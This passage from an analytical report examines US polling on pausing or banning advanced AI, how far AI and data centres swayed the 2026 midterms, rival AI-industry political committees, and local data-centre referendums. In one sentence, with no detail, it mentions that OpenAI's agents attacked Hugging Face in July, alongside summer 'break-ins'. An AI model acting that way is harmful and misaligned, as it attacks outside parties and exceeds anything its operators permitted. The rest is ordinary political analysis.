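| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until there is proof of safety | 64% support |

### China, treaties and medicine

The drawback of a pause or ban that American politicians mention most is losing to China, and several pollsters have included it in their questions.

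In two polls, most respondents favored caution in AI development even when the alternative was staying ahead of other countries. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

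Hardly anyone opposes being careful or responsible, however, and neither question makes respondents weigh care against the United States losing its lead. Napolitan News Service (2026) presented that tradeoff more directly in March, when it asked registered voters which was the bigger risk. 43% were more worried about letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% were more worried about strict regulation that might allow countries like China to lead, and 23% weren't sure. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats, although Republican leaders talk more about beating China.

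Support for restrictions shrinks but doesn't collapse when a question says that China might benefit. None of these three questions asked about a ban, which would be a larger sacrifice than strict regulation.

Support for a treaty is more clearly partisan. Fox News (2026) asked in May whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. The AI Policy Institute found broader support in June when it asked about shared safety standards and compared them to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. Voters supported the standards by 55% to 26%, and Republicans by 49% to 33%, even though they were told that China might go on developing AI without restrictions. Campaigners seeking Republican votes in the Senate would probably benefit from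 making the comparison to aviation.

A treaty also depends on opinion in other countries, where the evidence is thinner. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI, and a KPMG study in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought regulation was necessary. An MP can't learn from either figure whether constituents want a ban on superintelligence, since someone who only wants labels on AI-generated pictures would also have said yes.

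Campaigners may find it harder to answer the concern that a ban would slow medical progress. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good. On health care they were almost evenly divided, at 45% to 43%. The AI Policy Institute's questions about a ban on more powerful AI didn't mention medicine. Support for the ban would probably be lower if the questions warned of slower progress on new treatments, even if the only alternative offered were no regulation.

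### Fear of extinction

Most Americans worry about AI, but they worry less about extinction than about other risks. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Human extinction was the lowest of the risks reported, at 33% overall, 40% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans.

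A third of the population is still a lot of people to think that a technology has a high risk of killing everyone. Yet half of the respondents said AI was good for them personally.

Other polls seem to show far more or far less fear, mainly because they measure different levels of concern. The Blaze reports that 17% of Politico's respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. A headline could therefore put the share of frightened Americans at 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers it counted. The 37% who saw at least a significant risk are close to the 33% in the ABC poll. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, about three-quarters of voters in both parties agreed that AI *could eventually* threaten the human race, though even someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly agree with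 that.

People who see a risk don't always support a pause. In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of all respondents saw such a risk and didn't choose a pause. They may think that a pause wouldn't work, that China would ignore it or that the benefits are worth the danger.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
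|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, via The Pulse of NH | October 2026; adults | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
| Public First for Politico, via The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| YouGov, via Future of Life Institute | March 2025; adults | Concern that AI could end the human race | 37% concerned |
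| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, via Axios | 18–21 July 2023; 1,001 voters | Whether AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | About three in four in each party agree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026; 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in daily life | 55% more harm, 34% more good |

### Whether opposition has grown

In that July 2023 poll, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down. The 64% who now say AI is moving too fast were asked a different question, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the campaign has lost support. Measuring a trend requires a pollster to repeat a question in the same words.

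Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series, although its 2021 wording was slightly different. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% the following summer, and was still 52% in June 2026. Over the same period, the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 9%.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that negative opinion fell and then rose again. Young adults changed most. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figures rose by 11 points in one year. Part of the difference may come from the answer choices. Pew and Gallup let people say they feel both ways or see equal harm and good, and many do, while Quinnipiac reports only more harm, more good or no opinion.

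| Share of Americans | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55% |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | – | – | 56% | – | 63% | – |

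None of these questions mentions superintelligence, and Pew, Quinnipiac and Fox News all asked theirs before September 2026. The best evidence on Coxon's effect is a monthly Reuters/Ipsos question. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September. If both samples were about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference.

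Sign-ups to PauseAI rose nearly sevenfold in the week of Coxon's warning, while public opinion changed little or not at all. Most likely, the news prompted people who were already worried to act. If so, a campaign can grow a great deal without first persuading anyone new.

### What most Americans would accept

Compulsory safety checks have the most solid majority support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of voters wanted companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, while 22% preferred to leave that to the companies. Republicans favoured compulsory review by 62% to 24%. A legislator could therefore satisfy most voters by requiring tests, even without a ban.

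Voters are divided over who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The Sanders-Casar bill would give the job to a new federal department, which even voters who want AI controlled may not support.

For campaigners, the most useful finding may be that 82% want companies to demonstrate that they can control AI smarter than humans before building it. If nobody can do that with present methods, as MIRI and others argue, a law requiring it would stop superintelligence for now without an explicit ban. Such a law would probably start with more public support than a ban, including among Republicans. But the argument would then be about what counts as a demonstration, and AI companies would offer their own tests as proof.

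## Whether opposition to advanced AI decides votes

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but a majority can lose on an issue if few of its members base their vote on it. Suppose 700 of a district's 1,000 voters want strict limits on AI and 300 oppose them. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who supports limits stands to gain 7 votes and lose 30.

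A well-funded minority can also influence an election without talking about its issue. In December 2025 Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of political committees, released an ad for Chris Gober, who was running for Congress in Texas. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the ad called him a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI directly. Viewers might therefore not have known the sponsor's goals, though Gober presumably knew them.

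The minority also usually has the easier task. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a federal bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so a determined opponent can stop or weaken it more easily than supporters can pass it.

### Where voters ranked AI

AI was not near the top of voters' concerns in 2026. Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without offering a list, so people mention only what is already on their minds. In polling up to August, the leading answers were the economy and the government itself, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026).

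In an October Gallup poll, half of registered voters called the economy extremely important to their vote, half said the same of healthcare and 47% of the war in Iran, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Climate change came last of the 11 issues, at 29%, despite having had a mass movement for decades. A large movement evidently doesn't guarantee that voters will put its issue first.

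CBS News (2026) reported that voters in the exit poll for the 3 November elections again chose the economy from a list as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. Voters gave AI data centres more weight when the question didn't make them choose between issues. In Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption at least a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, so voters apply that label readily. The Associated Press, in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, concluded that data centres were not a particularly motivating issue.

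NBC, CBS and the Associated Press all published versions of this result, but they used the same survey of about 100,000 voters, as the Associated Press explains in *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, so their reports don't independently confirm each other. Chance is unlikely to have distorted a survey that large, but any problem with the question would affect all three reports. The question was also about data centres, so the result doesn't show how many people voted because of superintelligence.

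No pollster seems to have asked voters to rank AI against other issues in the same words before and after the summer's break-ins and warnings, so nobody can say how far it rose. The indirect evidence is mostly about data centres. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local votes on them for the whole year, but about 40 took place on 3 November alone. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centres, though Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, wrote that few people had heard of a data centre two years earlier. That growth was well under way before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

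### Whether data centres decided races

The Associated Press reported that Democrats won Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Many of the winners had promised to restrict data centres.

Ohio's Senate race is the one that data centres are most likely to have decided. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, built his campaign around them and called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). He would have lost if about 2.5% of voters had switched to Husted. If Ohio resembled the country, where 23% of voters called data centres crucial, the issue would have decided the seat if it moved only about one in nine of those voters from Husted to Brown.

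But other causes could have moved 2.5% of voters just as easily. President Trump's approval was 38% in early exit polls. The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and that voters were angry about living costs and the war. These conditions would have helped even a Democrat who never mentioned data centres.

*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers who most strongly supported data centres were the most likely to lose their seats. If most of them were Republicans, many would have lost anyway. A better test would compare them with Republicans in similar districts who criticised data centres.

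Surveys of individual voters give mixed evidence. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of local data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics, but some respondents may have adopted their view of data centres from a candidate they already liked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates because party loyalty mattered more to most of them.

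### What the AI committees bought

Two rival networks of political committees together spent over $110 million. Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state laws. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, set up Public First, which wants stricter regulation. The totals below come from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
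| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates held safe seats. November was also a weak test of the power of either network's money. An Intercept analysis of federal records up to late October, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

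The most direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. The industry group Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much, so spending alone can't explain the result.

Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, and the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would give no more.

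In South Carolina, two industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. The industry's spending seems to have bought less loyalty than critics feared, at least on an issue that voters had begun to follow.

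Campaigners against superintelligence can't claim Public First's wins as their own, because the group supports oversight of advanced AI rather than a ban, and its largest known corporate donor builds the technology. But its spending helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state laws on AI. Legislators who already understand AI may be easier to brief on superintelligence than those who have only promised to lower electricity bills.

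### Forty local votes

The clearest defeats for the industry came in local referendums. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cited a tracking website's early figures of 45 measures and 33 wins for restrictions, taken the morning after the election, when another six restrictions seemed likely to pass. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a final count of 41 measures in 10 states, with voters favouring new limits in 40. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, counted 47 referendums in 12 states and found that restrictions had won 44 of the 45 with final results. By both later counts, the industry won only in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings on large industrial projects.

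Few of the measures were outright bans, though the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted for bans by 76% and 77%. More often, particularly in the Midwest, voters capped a data centre's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. One measure in Maine halted construction for 180 days, and one in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

The group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The majority won anyway because voters in a referendum decide a single issue. In the imaginary district of 1,000 voters, the 700 who want limits would lose their candidate's support, but they would easily win a referendum even if most of them hardly cared about the issue.

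However, someone has to care enough to force a vote. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials. Earlier in the year, opponents of a data centre zone in Frederick County, Maryland, needed 15,611 valid signatures to seek a referendum and collected 21,029. No group campaigning against superintelligence has shown comparable strength in any county.

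The United States has no national referendums, so campaigners can't put a federal ban to a national vote. They could try state votes where citizens are allowed to propose laws.

### Water, bills and distrust of AI

Most people who oppose data centres give local reasons. In the August survey, respondents explained their opposition in their own words. The most common reason was environmental damage (28%), followed by the effect on quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its makers (13%) and utility costs (10%). If those percentages cover everyone surveyed, about one opponent in five mentioned distrust of AI. If they cover only opponents, it was about one in eight. Some of those who mentioned distrust probably had lost jobs or fake videos in mind, so the number thinking of superintelligence must be smaller still.

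Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Capital B that when he asked people what was wrong in their lives, they almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear of losing their jobs, rising energy prices and the power of "Big Tech oligarchs". He did not list losing control of advanced AI, though he has every reason to connect the backlash to its dangers.

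Views on AI and on data centres overlap somewhat. In the exit poll, people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to having one nearby. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won re-election decisively, used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that AI risks human extinction. He probably didn't think that raising extinction on election night would embarrass him.

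But a company can answer most local complaints without slowing its AI research, by paying for its own power plant, recycling its cooling water or building elsewhere. On the Thursday after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. Local restrictions might still slow AI by making computing power scarcer, even if voters didn't intend that. They might also just move data centres elsewhere, since analysts at Morgan Stanley expect new state rules to leave some parts of the country open to them and others closed.

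A pollster could estimate how many opponents of local data centres might support a ban on superintelligence by asking them about a data centre hundreds of miles away, with its own power and water, that would train an AI smarter than any human. If most had no objection, campaigners would be wrong to count them as future supporters.

### An issue that neither party owns

In an AP-NORC poll, the largest group of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI. This gives campaigners an opening, because legislators in both parties can still compete for these voters. In Wisconsin, the parties competed over data centres, and pressure from a Republican opponent led the Democrat David Crowley, now governor-elect, to support a moratorium. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data centre permits before losing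 his seat. After the election, Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

The same distrust makes AI less likely to decide a vote, because someone who thinks both parties would handle it badly has no reason to choose between them on that issue. Campaigners can change that only if voters can see a difference between the candidates. If the difference always favours Democrats, though, the issue will become partisan.

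Voters may already link opposition to data centres with one party. Democrats spent more than three times as much as Republicans on ads about data centres, and those ads alone would lead many voters to make that link. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points, though the advocacy group Climate Power, which released the poll, has an interest in the result.

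A campaign for a ban needs votes from both parties. An early count in Tom's Guide's *Here's what James Talarico, Abdul El-Sayed and other US midterm election winners* (2026) gave Democrats 54 Senate seats, with two undecided. Even if they won both and all voted together, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required for most laws and 11 to ratify a treaty.

### A major issue by which measure

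Data centres had become a major political issue by the end of 2026, judging by how politicians behaved. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be much more afraid of being at odds with voters than of the industry's money.

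Advanced AI had not become a major voting issue in the stricter sense of deciding many people's votes. Voters put the economy, democracy and corruption well ahead even of data centres, and the main exit poll reports included no figure for superintelligence. Researchers could measure its effect by showing voters pairs of imaginary candidates who differ at random in party, economic policy and position on a ban, then recording how often the ban changes their choice. Even an effect of two or three percentage points would interest a candidate in a race as close as Ohio's.
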